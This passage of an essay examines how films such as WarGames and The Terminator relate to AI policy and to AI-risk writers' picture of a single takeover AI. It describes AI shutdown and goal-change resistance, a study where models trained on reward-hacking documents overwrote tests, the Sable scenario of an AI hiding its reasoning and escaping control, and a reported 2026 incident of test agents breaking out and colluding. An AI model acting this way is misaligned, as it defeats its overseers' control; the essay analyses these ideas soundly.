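The film also influenced Congress. According to Kevin Bankston, a lawyer who specialises in technology and privacy, committees watched clips from it while they considered the first federal laws against hacking, which led to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Representative Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, objected that NSDD-145 gave a spy agency authority over civilian computers, and he got a law passed that overrode that part of the directive.

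David Scott Lewis, a hacker on whom the writers partly modelled their hero, told MEL Magazine that after Reagan saw the film, both superpowers took more of their weapons systems offline and put more people in the loop. He offered no document for this, and the published directive contains no such order. This claim would matter most here because it concerns machines in charge of weapons, but it has the least support.

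### How much the film added

Bankston thinks that no other film or text has affected American cybersecurity policy more directly than *WarGames*. He may be right, but the government was already working on the problem. NSDD-145 replaced an earlier presidential directive, PD-24, and ordered agencies to continue the work they had begun under it. Latham could answer so quickly because he already knew that outsiders could get into military computers.

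The film-makers had also learned about the problem from an expert. Lasker lived near the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force, and met Willis Ware, a computer scientist there. Ware told him that officers who boasted that their systems were invulnerable often left a way in so that they could work from home at weekends. Bankston says that Ware had been warning the Pentagon about intruders for years, but officials had ignored him. His warning then reached the Pentagon through the president, who had seen the film.

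David Kirby, who studies scientists' work on films, calls this the "WarGames effect". He found that many scientists advise on films hoping to frighten the public into supporting their cause. Some advisers on the asteroid films of 1998 wanted people to stop laughing at the idea of an impact. In cases like these, experts use a film to draw attention to an idea they already have. An influence on Good or Bostrom would have to run the other way, with a film giving an expert an idea about his own subject.

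Reagan also watched several hundred films as president, according to the Reagan Library's list, including *Return of the Jedi* and *The Star Chamber* on the two nights before *WarGames*. Historians have few stories of a film changing his policy, which suggests that most of these films had no such effect. Weinberg insists that Reagan watched films to be entertained and had settled his views on nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union long before. That is compatible with Kaplan's account, because Reagan could have had firm views on nuclear weapons without having any on computer passwords.

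The film probably explains why the president asked about computer security in June 1983. Latham's expertise and the earlier policy explain most of the directive's contents. Nobody can know whether Latham would have written something similar a few years later without the film.

### President Biden and the Entity

The villain of *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) is a single rogue, sentient AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine and kills the crew in the opening minutes. It is much closer to the single-agent picture than a teenage hacker is. President Biden watched the film at Camp David before he signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023.

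*Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), an Associated Press report, quotes Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, who watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* with Biden. "If he hadn't already been concerned" about AI before the film, Reed said, Biden "saw plenty more to worry about". Reed's remark implies that Biden was already worried. Two days later Fortune (2023) reported that the Entity, the film's rogue AI, had "helped inspire Biden to sign" the order. It quoted the same remark as evidence, though Reed had not said why Biden signed it.

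Boak and O'Brien describe many other influences on Biden. He had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard software copy a voice from a three-second sample. His science advisers and his cabinet had each discussed AI at two meetings. In June, before the film opened in July, he told campaigners in San Francisco to take as long as they needed. Labour and civil rights groups were pressing him about present harms. The reporters connect the fake images and voices directly to a provision on labelling AI-generated material, but they don't connect the film to any provision.

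The order required leading developers to share their safety test results with the government. Someone afraid of the Entity would have wanted that, but so would someone afraid of almost any other misuse of a powerful model.

The Reagan case can be traced because each step has its own evidence. A diary gives the date of the viewing, witnesses describe the question he asked, a named official answered it, and anyone can compare the resulting document with the plot. In Biden's case there is a viewing and a witness, but no question and no official sent to find an answer. There is usually even less evidence for the theorists. Good, for example, did not name the story he had in mind when he wrote about a machine that refused to design its successor.

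### Generals and the Terminator

American defence officials have used *The Terminator* more often as a figure of speech. Reynolds (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, collected several examples. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum", the question of how anyone would know what was in the mind of a machine that could kill. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that decide faster than people do, even if they decide badly.

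Reynolds worries that this language distracts from less dramatic uses of AI, such as sorting data to choose targets, and that it encourages an arms race because no side wants to be the one without Terminator-like weapons.

The word "Terminator" has a different meaning at the Pentagon than in Cameron's film, where the robots serve Skynet in its war against all of humanity. Work's Terminators fight for rival governments, so the danger he described is competition between states that each have many machines. An official's reference to the film is therefore poor evidence that the official expects a single AI to take power.

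### Young and Carpenter's survey

The cases of two presidents and a few generals are weak evidence about ordinary viewers. Surveys often find that people who watch more science fiction have different attitudes to robots or AI, but those attitudes may have led them to watch it. An experiment can test whether watching changes attitudes.

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter ran a study of opinion about autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots", and opponents of a ban accuse the campaigners of frightening people with images from films. Young and Carpenter published the full study in 2018 and summarised it for Good Authority, a website where political scientists write for the public.

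Researchers asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular films and series they had seen from a list that included several featuring killer robots. Half answered the film questions before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so they had the films in mind, and half answered them afterwards. The researchers also tested whether the phrase "killer robots" itself changed people's views.

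The phrase "killer robots" made no difference. In an earlier survey, Carpenter had also found that support for the campaign against the weapons stayed the same whether or not its name included the phrase. Asking the film questions first made no significant difference across the whole sample either. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and more strongly so if the film questions came first. This pattern appeared only among the keenest fans.

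Young and Carpenter call the effect among fans strong without putting a number on it in their summary. The size of the sample helps in judging it. With 500 people in each half and opinion evenly divided, the margin of error on the difference between the halves is about 6 percentage points:

1.96 × √(0.25/500 + 0.25/500) ≈ 0.06

The survey could easily have missed an effect of 3 or 4 points on the general public. The margin of error is much wider for the fans. If they were a tenth of the sample (an invented figure), each half would have 50 of them and the margin would be about 20 points. Only a very large effect would show up in a group that small, and chance could produce a result that looked like a large effect.

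The result is also limited because Young and Carpenter reminded people of films they had already seen instead of showing them one. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a reminder, not the effect of seeing *The Terminator* at 15. The finding that fans are more opposed doesn't show whether the fandom or the opposition came first. Psychologists who showed people a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a leading role found that it gave them a clearer idea of humanoid robots than a control film did, which suggests that watching a single film can change how people understand a technology.

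Giving people a reason seems to have a broader effect than using a frightening label. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, writing on the blog Duck of Minerva (2016), reported that public support for autonomous weapons rises when researchers present them as more necessary. Young and Carpenter's respondents gave mostly moral and tactical reasons for opposing the weapons, and few mentioned science fiction. That is only weak evidence that science fiction did not influence them, since people often forget where they picked up a belief.

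None of these experiments tests whether stories lead people to expect one machine rather than many. Autonomous weapons would come in large numbers and belong to armies, so a person could be terrified of them without ever having thought about a single AI taking power. Researchers could test the effect directly by randomly assigning people to watch something unrelated, a film with several independent AIs, or *Colossus*. Some weeks later, they would ask the participants how they think advanced AI might go wrong and count how many describe one system and how many describe several.

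### The skull on the news page

Picture editors routinely illustrate articles about AI with the chrome skull of the T-800, the robot Arnold Schwarzenegger plays in *The Terminator*, according to the BBC's *How 1984's The Terminator predicted our AI fears*. Even readers who have never seen the film therefore encounter it in the news. The article also argues that Skynet, the film's computer, has replaced HAL as the main image of AI gone wrong, although the characters say its name only twice.

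Skynet has no body, so editors illustrate articles about AI with the Terminator robot. Readers who know the plot may think of the computer behind it, while others see a walking skeleton with red eyes. The picture makes AI look hostile but doesn't show whether there is one AI or many. Good Authority notes that news outlets used similar images for articles about a treaty on autonomous weapons, a subject that has nothing to do with a single ruling computer.

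Experts can watch *The Terminator* without coming away worried about AI. According to the BBC, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, enjoyed the film in 1984 and was pleased that Skynet was a neural network, because this made his unfashionable technology look promising. Almost forty years later he began warning publicly that AI could destroy humanity, and he is now one of the best-known people doing so.

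### Stories as training data

A theorist who watches *2001* might come to expect a certain kind of danger, but stories can also affect AI systems directly. A language model learns to predict the next word across a very large amount of text, some of it about AIs that lie, resist shutdown or kill people. When developers tell the model that it is an AI, it may behave as the AIs in those texts usually do. If that happened, the stories would have helped to cause some of the behaviour that the theory predicts, whether or not Bostrom or anyone else got the theory from a film.

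Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, tested a narrow version of this idea in *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Nathan Hu and colleagues, 2025). They trained models on invented documents that discussed whether Claude tends to cheat on its tasks but gave no examples of how to cheat. Models trained on the claim that Claude often cheats became more inclined to flatter users and reason deceptively, and occasionally tried to overwrite the tests that checked their code. Further training of the kind companies use before release removed the most serious of these behaviours.

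In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues trained models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and varied how much of the training text described well-behaved or badly behaved AIs. Extra documents about misaligned AIs made the models behave worse. Extra documents about well-behaved AIs cut the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened both effects but did not remove them.

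These experiments are much better controlled than any available evidence about Reagan or Good, because the researchers could train the same model again on different texts. But the added documents were synthetic, so the results do not measure the effect of *Colossus* or *The Terminator*, which make up a tiny part of a large model's training data. The models in the second study are also small by current standards. Essays that warn about AI may also influence models, since they are in the training data too and describe deception and resistance to shutdown in more detail than most novels do.

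## How AI risk writers set themselves apart from the films

I. J. Good thought that science fiction was sometimes worth taking seriously, and Vinge wrote it himself. Later writers on AI risk met people who had seen *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* (1999), in which machines keep humanity asleep in capsules, and who assumed that the warnings came from those films. Since 2001 these writers have regularly explained what the films get wrong. If the films did influence the writers' own picture of the danger, that influence is most likely to survive in the parts they never thought to dispute.

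### Evil Hollywood AIs

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) described how to design a Friendly AI, which would benefit people and keep doing so after becoming far more intelligent than they are. He called the opposite "Evil Hollywood AI", and his examples were the agents in *The Matrix*, who hunt down rebellious humans, and Skynet in *Terminator 2*.

Yudkowsky's main objection was that rebellion comes naturally only to creatures that evolved. Our ancestors lived in tribes where politics helped decide who got food and mates, so people evolved to notice exploitation, resent it and try to replace the chief. He thought nobody would put all that into an AI by accident. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), the short introduction to his theory, compares the idea of this happening to expecting pepperoni pizzas to grow on palm trees. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI might try to exterminate humanity,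 but guaranteed that it would not first make a speech about humans being as obsolete as the dinosaurs, as an agent does in *The Matrix*.

The short introduction also explains why an AI might resist its owners without resenting them. Suppose an AI in a car factory has the ultimate goal of painting cars green, and the owners decide they want red ones. The AI predicts that if they change its goal, it will paint cars red. That future is worse by its current goal, so it resists the change, without needing anger or a fear of death. Yudkowsky thought a fairly small amount of design work would prevent this, by making the AI treat its goals as its best guess at what the programmers meant, so that it would want them to correct its mistakes.

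He also listed clichés about AIs in films. The AIs all understand spoken English perfectly, even when they badly misunderstand their instructions. They all behave like emotionally repressed humans, and the evil ones feel a need to justify themselves. He considered two other clichés "actually fairly realistic": that a spaceship's computer can beat any crew member at chess, as HAL does, and that a newborn AI can take over the world's computer networks in five minutes. So even while mocking the films, he accepted the idea of one machine gaining worldwide reach before anyone can react.

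The book ends with a reading list that includes a short section on "accurate and inaccurate depictions" in films. He praised *The Matrix* as a film but called its AIs unrealistic. The machines in the *Terminator* films, he wrote, "don't have enough personality to be Evil Hollywood AIs". This contradicts the beginning of the book, which gives Skynet as one of two examples of the type. His second opinion fits the films better, since Skynet never gives a speech. He also found something to admire in footage cut from *Terminator 2*, in which John Connor switches on the robot's ability to learn and tells it to pick up human behaviour. Without that footage, the robot seems to become more human just by spending time with people.

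### One operating system for the Solar System

Yudkowsky's picture of a good future also had one machine in charge. He thought a successful Friendly AI would probably set up a "Sysop" (system operator), a single operating system for the whole Solar System that would stop people from harming one another and otherwise leave them alone.

Yudkowsky reached this idea by arguing against Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, which has no such ruler. Most people in the novel live as software in "polises", independent communities at peace with one another. Yudkowsky found this peace implausible. If every new superintelligence founded its own polis, he argued, most might be good, but eventually one would be an aggressor and would swallow everyone not already behind strong defences. He compared this to turning over cards until the ace of spades comes up.

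If, for illustration, each new AI has a 1% chance of being an aggressor, the chance of having none among the first 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Among the first 500, it is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%. Perfect defences would not solve the problem either, because then nobody could rescue the inhabitants of a polis whose rulers tortured them.

The calculation treats every new AI as a separate draw and assumes nobody protects the people outside the existing polises. If the older ones inspected each newcomer or defended its neighbours, the odds would be much better. Yudkowsky left room for such objections. He wrote that the programmers should not decide whether to have a Sysop, because the answer depended on facts the AI would be better placed to work out. He included "No one entity can be trusted with power" among the claims that could count against a Sysop.

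In this case a novelist offered Yudkowsky a world with many powers, and he argued for replacing them with one. This shows that by 2001 he had a reason for wanting a single ruler and was not merely repeating a plot, though other stories may still have influenced him.

### The essay of 2007

By 2007 Yudkowsky was complaining that when he brought up advanced AI, more than half the time the first response was a comparison with *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he explains why he thought this was a bad way to start the discussion, and admits that he had himself argued about one of Vinge's characters as if the character were real.

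A novelist has to decide every detail, down to the colour of a character's earrings, and cannot write "I don't know" or call something 30% likely, as a forecaster can. Yudkowsky made the point with a parody in which a space hero carries the only weapon that works against the monsters, which is a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20%, and a black disc from the ruins of Stonehenge with 45%.

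A film also presents a very detailed hypothesis without the evidence needed to single it out. Yudkowsky measured this evidence in bits. Each bit halves the number of possibilities, so it takes ten bits to single out one possibility among 1,024 (2¹⁰). He treated the future shown in *The Matrix* as a 100-bit proposition, one possibility among 2¹⁰⁰. Collecting 98 bits of evidence would narrow these down to about four. Someone who begins by asking whether AIs will put people in capsules is debating the last two bits without having gathered the first 98.

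The figure of 100 is an illustration, since nobody has counted the alternatives to *The Matrix*. Yudkowsky's argument is also much stronger against the films' plots than against the general idea they share with the single-agent picture. The idea of humans in capsules, wired into a simulated world, is very specific. "A machine takes power" leaves out nearly all the detail, so it needs far less evidence before it is worth discussing.

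His last complaint was that the film sets the terms of the debate. Journalists asked him whether the future would be more like *2001* or *A.I.*, Steven Spielberg's film about a robot child, though they never told him it would be like *2001*. He compared this to asking whether the government should cut benefits for disabled veterans or raise taxes on the rich. People who start from *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* ask who will win the war, and never ask how many kinds of mind an engineer could build or how much depends on what people do beforehand.

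Yudkowsky thinks viewers know that the films are fiction but treat them as events on another planet. Nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of Skynet's attack in *Terminator 2*. Yet when he asked people to suppose that someone built a very smart AI, they replied, "But didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?"

He suggested imagining "a superintelligence snapping nanotechnological fingers" instead of robot armies that defeat humanity after a long struggle. He meant an AI so far ahead that it wins at once, using machines built on the scale of molecules. The phrase is only a passing contrast, but it describes a specific scenario, with one agent, a sudden victory and a particular technology. By his own rule, each of these needs evidence before it deserves special attention. His list of things that films make people overlook did not include the possibility of many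 powerful AIs sharing the world.

### Good-story bias

Yudkowsky's essay quotes an earlier warning by Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), about what he called good-story bias. Bostrom argued that if films, television and novels shape our sense of which futures are realistic, we will overestimate the scenarios that make good stories. He pointed out that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning, though this might be much more probable than human heroes defeating an army of robots. He proposed putting more trust in boring hypotheses and less in dramatic ones.

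Bostrom did not measure the bias. He said it "could be quite powerful", and he described the evidence on how people misjudge risks as ambiguous. The rule also does not specify how large the correction should be.

Correcting for the bias towards scenarios that make good films seems to help the single-agent picture in one way and hurt it in another. A superintelligence that wins without a fight would make a poor film, so readers who make the correction should take it more seriously. But one villain with a name and a voice is easier to put on a screen than thousands of companies whose software gradually pushes people aside, so the same correction should favour Critch and Russell's production web over any single machine.

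Bostrom did not apply the idea to the number of AIs, but he included a duller danger with many actors in the same paper. He worried that competition could slowly wear away what people value. In a race to colonise space, for example, the winners would be whatever spent all its resources on sending out more probes. He thought such a process might be impossible to stop once it had begun. He listed this alongside dangers that fit the single-agent picture, including a badly programmed superintelligence that "takes over and implements the faulty goals" it has received.

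### Russell and the wrong robot

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, has also objected to the films. In a 2014 comment for the website Edge, he wrote that the main concern was the ability to make high-quality decisions, not "spooky emergent consciousness". A system that pursues an objective will often push whatever the objective omits to an extreme. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he gives the example of an AI asked to reverse the acidification of the oceans. It finds a chemical reaction that works quickly but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

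Russell explained resistance to shutdown in a similar way. A robot cannot fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so a robot with that task has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct.

His complaint about the picture of the Terminator was more practical. The picture made people think autonomous weapons were science fiction, when armies could already buy them. In his 2021 BBC Reith Lectures, he said he had tried and failed to persuade journalists to stop using it for every article about these weapons. He has nevertheless been willing to discuss films to teach people about AI. Penguin, his publisher, has a page titled *Stuart Russell* with a video in which he comments on films including *Terminator 2*, *Ex Machina* and *WALL-E*.

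In a 2018 interview with the author and podcaster Sam Harris, Yudkowsky said that people on all sides were tired of seeing the Terminator above every article on AI risk. He added that nobody sensible thought computers would spontaneously develop a desire to be nasty to humans.

### Sable

Yudkowsky later told a story of his own in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the later name of the Singularity Institute). The book includes a long scenario about an invented AI called Sable. A company named Galvanic has trained its AIs not to escape, using half a dozen tricks that worked on earlier models. While Sable is working on difficult mathematics, its thoughts drift into something like a new language, with different content as well as different words, so the trick that should have raised an alarm fails.

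Sable then copies itself out of the company's control, obtains money, and works through people who do not know whom they are helping. Eventually it releases a disease that makes humanity depend on AI for treatment. It doesn't hate anyone, and there is no war with robots that the heroes could win. It is still a single agent, however many copies it has. The older fictional computer it most resembles is P-1, which also grows in secret on other people's machines.

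Yudkowsky and Soares did not claim that events would follow this course. They compared the situation to a chess game against a very strong program, where a spectator can be confident about who will win without being able to predict the moves. This answers the objection about probabilities, because the scenario illustrates an argument made elsewhere in the book. But it does not remove the psychological effect that Yudkowsky described in 2007. A reader who finishes the book will find it easier to imagine Sable than a world of several competing AIs, just as film-goers find it easy to imagine Skynet.

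According to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the makers of a video version changed how Sable gets past its training, for simplicity and to make it more like current AIs. Critics have also directed the complaint about fiction at the book itself. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists a response by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu titled "Unfalsifiable stories of doom".

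### Amodei's country of geniuses

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that some of the least sensible voices on AI risk had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024. He thought their "off-putting language reminiscent of religion or science fiction" contributed to a backlash. The essay itself opens with a scene from the film *Contact*, and its section on AIs that escape human control is titled "I'm sorry, Dave", HAL's line when it refuses to let Bowman back into the ship.

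He also thought that training a model on fiction about rebellion might lead it to expect itself to rebel.

This partly reverses Yudkowsky's 2001 argument that human feelings would not appear in an AI unless somebody built them in, which nobody expected programmers to do. But developers train language models on human writing, including the speeches of the Evil Hollywood AI, and Amodei says the models inherit a wide range of humanlike motives and personalities from that writing. He therefore takes seriously the possibility of a model that is paranoid or violent, or that enjoys the idea of being an evil mastermind.

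Amodei was more sceptical about the single narrow goal. He wrote that a common argument for catastrophe assumes an AI pursues one coherent aim with complete consistency, but that real models are much messier. He also pictured many copies of an AI rather than one machine, asking readers to imagine 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, in "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The copies might work on unrelated tasks or cooperate as people do.

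Amodei argued that many AIs might not keep one another in check, because companies train their systems in similar ways, so the systems may fail in similar ways, and all of them may come from a very small number of original models. As an invented example, suppose that ten AIs each have a 10% chance of turning against people. The chance that all ten do so is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but one in ten if they are copies of one model with the same flaw. In his account, a shared flaw could make many machines nearly as dangerous as one.

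### What they rejected and what they kept

| Feature of the films | Yudkowsky, 2001 and 2007 | Bostrom | Russell | Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Amodei, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malice | Rejected | Replaced with faulty goals | Rejected | Rejected | Possible, learned from human writing |
| Consciousness | Kept as knowledge of its own code | Left open | Rejected as beside the point | Set aside | No position |
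| Robot bodies | Rejected | Doubted | Objected to the picture | Secondary | Useful, perhaps unnecessary |
| A war humans can win | Rejected | Doubted | No position | Rejected | Thought AI would have a good chance of winning |
| Self-improvement | Made central | Made central | Accepted as possible | Kept | Kept; already beginning |
| Resisting shutdown | Kept as resistance to new goals | Kept | Kept as a means to any goal | Kept | Kept; seen in laboratory tests |
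| One machine | Kept | Kept as a leading case | Kept in 2019, questioned in 2023 | Kept, with many copies | Replaced with many copies of a few models |

On one reading of this history, the writers rejected the fictional computers' motives but kept the idea of a single machine. This reading fits Sable, and it fits Yudkowsky, who argued at length that an AI would not feel resentment but still expected one AI to decide the future. It fits Bostrom less well because he has always discussed worlds with several powers, although his most detailed scenarios concern only one.

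AI risk writers dropped the robot armies and the war that humans can win. They kept the computer that fights being switched off, but gave a new reason for its resistance. The idea of a self-improving machine hardly comes from the famous films, since I. J. Good described it before any of them and only *Terminator 2* hints at it.

The machines in the films were not always driven by the malice that AI risk writers rejected. AM hates people, but Skynet launches its missiles because it sees them as a threat, and HAL wants to complete its mission. The writers were often correcting a popular impression of the films, and the grinning skull on the news pages contributed to that impression. Amodei hardly fits the reading that these writers kept the single machine and rejected its malice. By 2026 he had allowed for malice and dropped the single machine.

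### Writers who dropped the single machine

The AI researcher Paul Christiano opened his essay *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) by rejecting the "stereotyped image" of a powerful, malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage, and he described two alternatives.

In the first scenario, AI makes people much better at getting whatever they can measure. It is easier to train a system to reduce the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to train it to persuade people than to help them find out what is true. The figures improve while what they are meant to measure gets worse, and people gradually lose the ability to notice or correct this. In the second scenario, some AIs come to seek influence because behaving well during training was a good way to gain it. Society comes to rely on many of these systems. Then a war, a cyberattack or some other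 shock makes large numbers of them fail at once, and people cannot recover.

Neither version needs one mastermind, but removing the mastermind did not remove the violence. The journalist Dylan Matthews presented Christiano's ideas in a Vox article titled "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier", and took "influence" to mean influence over people's minds. Christiano replied that he meant it to include control of the military, and that his second scenario "really is more like Terminator".

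Three works of 2025 developed the alternatives. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments and companies look after people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did all that work, this incentive would weaken, and people could lose control without any AI plotting to take it. Lewis Hammond and colleagues sorted the dangers of interacting systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. Colossus's dealings with Guardian are an example of collusion. Nenad Tomašev and colleagues suggested in *Distributional AGI Safety* that human-level ability might first appear in a group of cooperating agents, none of which has it alone.

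None of these writers mainly blames fiction for the older picture. Christiano called it a stereotype without tracing it to a film. Tomašev and colleagues described it as an assumption behind most safety research, and in 2023 Critch and Russell had made a similar observation about research papers. They had a motive to blame Hollywood, because doing so would have made the older picture look less respectable, but they pointed to their own field. That is mild evidence that the films had no large influence on it. The evidence would be stronger if any of them had investigated where the assumption came from.

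Meanwhile, journalists continued to compare real events with Skynet. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of the test and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) began its article with "To be fair, James Cameron did warn us." A month later METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which described something less like the film. About 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how the test was scored, and METR did not describe any hostility to humanity.

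### The case for Skynet

Some people who worry about AI think this distancing has gone too far. In a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a blogger called skluug objected to an interview in which the journalist Kelsey Piper told Matthew Yglesias that stories about robots with a deep loathing for humanity had damaged work on AI risk. Asked "is that for real?", skluug would have said yes, apart from the time travel. People may build AI that is more powerful than they are, and it may not share their goals. Those two possibilities make rogue AI both a believable plot and a reason to worry.

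Skluug's best evidence was the dialogue. Reese says that Skynet "saw all people as a threat", and in the second film it fights back when its operators try to pull the plug. It therefore acts for the reason Yudkowsky and Russell give, that people stand in the way of its goals. Skluug called the film a fairly faithful version of the scenario Yudkowsky and Bostrom describe, in which a single AI quickly becomes able to endanger humanity. He conceded that the machines never do anything especially clever and that the fight is too even, because otherwise there would be no film. In his view this made the real danger "worse than Terminator", but that is no reason to deny the resemblance.

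He also suspected that advocates deny the resemblance for a less creditable reason. People think the film is silly, and advocates do not want to look silly. He thought the denial would backfire when they went on to describe machines killing everyone. He pointed to the asteroid films of 1998 as a model for using films, since the philosopher Toby Ord credits them with helping to win support for asteroid defence.

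Yglesias agreed in his newsletter, Slow Boring, where *The case for Terminator analogies* recommends talking about Skynet and leaving out the android with the shotgun. He thought that Skynet had some kind of instruction to eliminate threats and decided that all humans were threats, a slightly different reading from skluug's. He argued that most people will never read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which he admitted he had only skimmed. He added that AI researchers who see no danger complain about the films, and took this as a sign that the worried ones should use them.

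Yglesias also valued the films for their politics. In *Terminator 2* the heroes destroy the research that leads to Skynet, but the third film reveals that they only delayed it. He thought this was realistic, because the American military competes with those of Russia and China, and none of them would stop because of one act of sabotage or one country's law. He concluded that somebody would have to solve the technical problem of building a safe AI.

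Commenters on skluug's post replied that the comparison puts off the people who matter most. Many engineers and officials were already sceptical and busy, and would quickly dismiss an idea that sounded like a film. They might also suspect that the person warning them had got the worry from the film. Others complained that viewers of *The Terminator* may wrongly conclude that software without a body is harmless, or that humans could win a war after the AI had turned on them. Skluug accepted that he had been too quick to call the denials dishonest, and that whether to make the comparison depends on the audience. He still thought that large public spending on safety would need a message that ordinary voters could understand.

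This disagreement resembles a wider one about tone. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes a moderate camp that wants to keep on good terms with universities, companies and governments, and a blunt one that thinks the public is tired of carefully tested messages. Each side believes its approach is both honest and better publicity. Neither had much evidence. One commenter on the forum suggested testing the messages on focus groups. Another said that, in his experience, people easily set aside the time travel and found the danger more real because they had seen the film.

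The argument about publicity came from a disagreement about which danger people meant. Piper had offered Yglesias a different comparison, the cigarette company Philip Morris. A company that keeps harming its customers because the business is profitable has much in common with the automated firms in Critch and Russell's production web and almost nothing with Skynet. Skluug replied that the existential threats that worried him most looked much more like *The Terminator*. Which comparison seems better depends on whether one expects a single AI to take power or expects many profitable systems.

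## The case that the single-agent picture stands on its own argument

The case for expecting a single AI to take power doesn't depend on films. Nick Bostrom reached the idea from premises about technology and competition, briefly in his 2005 note on singletons and much more fully in *Superintelligence* (2014). In his argument, a machine becomes able to improve itself, one project reaches that point before the others, the gap between them widens, and the leader uses its advantage to stop anyone from catching up. Any of these steps could fail, but none of them involves hatred, consciousness or control of missiles.

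### From self-improvement to one winner

For the first step, Bostrom writes the speed at which a system becomes more intelligent as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first people supply nearly all the effort. As the system gets better at AI research, it supplies more, until it contributes more than its developers and the rest of the world together. Bostrom calls this point the crossover. From then on, every improvement adds to the effort behind the next one. If recalcitrance stays constant, capability doubles at regular intervals. If the system also becomes easier to improve, the intervals get shorter.

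Bostrom expected recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, to be fairly low around the human level, because a project could buy more computers for a program that had proved itself, and a program able to understand text could absorb the internet. He admitted that nobody knew how recalcitrance would change as a system improved. The first such system might need supercomputers too expensive to buy more of, and he did not rule out a slow transition.

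The second step of the argument requires only a lead of ordinary length. Bostrom compared when the leading country and its nearest rival acquired six technologies that mattered to the superpowers, such as the atomic bomb and the satellite. The shortest gap was about one month, for putting a person in space, and the longest was 60 months, for missiles with several independently aimed warheads.

Whether such a lead matters depends on how long the transition takes. If it takes days, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second begins, but if it takes decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. In Bostrom's most interesting case, which lies between these, a project needs nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, and its rival is six months behind. The two projects overlap for half a year,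 but when the leader finishes, the rival is three months short of the crossover and most of its progress still depends on people.

The last step is about what the leader does with its advantage. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to rule the world. Bostrom notes that Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann both advocated launching or threatening a first strike. The government instead proposed in 1946 to put nuclear technology under an international agency, and Stalin refused. Bostrom thought an AI might be less restrained. Most people would not bet everything they own on a coin toss to double it. They also follow rules even when breaking them would benefit them, and they hesitate before irreversible steps that nobody has tried. An AI that always wants more of something need not share any of these habits.

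In his note on singletons, Bostrom added that such a regime might last for ever, since surveillance and other security technologies could let it suppress every internal challenge. He judged it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. That estimate included democratic world governments, so it was not the chance of an AI takeover. One of his reasons was the long historical trend from bands of hunters to chiefdoms, nation states and international organisations.

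The argument also assumes that the copies or parts of one AI would act as a single agent. KatjaGrace (2014) points out in *Superintelligence 7*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, that great capability is different from strategic advantage. The copies of one AI program might together do more valuable work than all of humanity and still not amount to one power, because different people could control different copies. Bostrom expected the parts of an AI to be perfectly loyal, unlike a company's staff, who can sell its secrets or leave for a competitor. If an AI's parts are not loyal to one another, one program could win without producing a single dominant agent.

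### What a six-month lead is worth

The importance of speed is easier to see with numbers. Imagine two projects on the same exponential path, one of them six months ahead, with no contact between them. The leader's advantage is

ratio = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

| Capability doubles every | Doublings in six months | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.5 | 1.4 times |
| Month | 6 | 64 times |
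| Week | 26 | About 67 million times |

The calendar gap is the same in every row. A project 1.4 times as capable as its rival has a good competitive position, of the kind companies regularly win and lose. A project 67 million times as capable could presumably do what it liked. Two people who assume weekly and yearly doubling will therefore disagree about whether there will be one winner, even if they agree about everything else.

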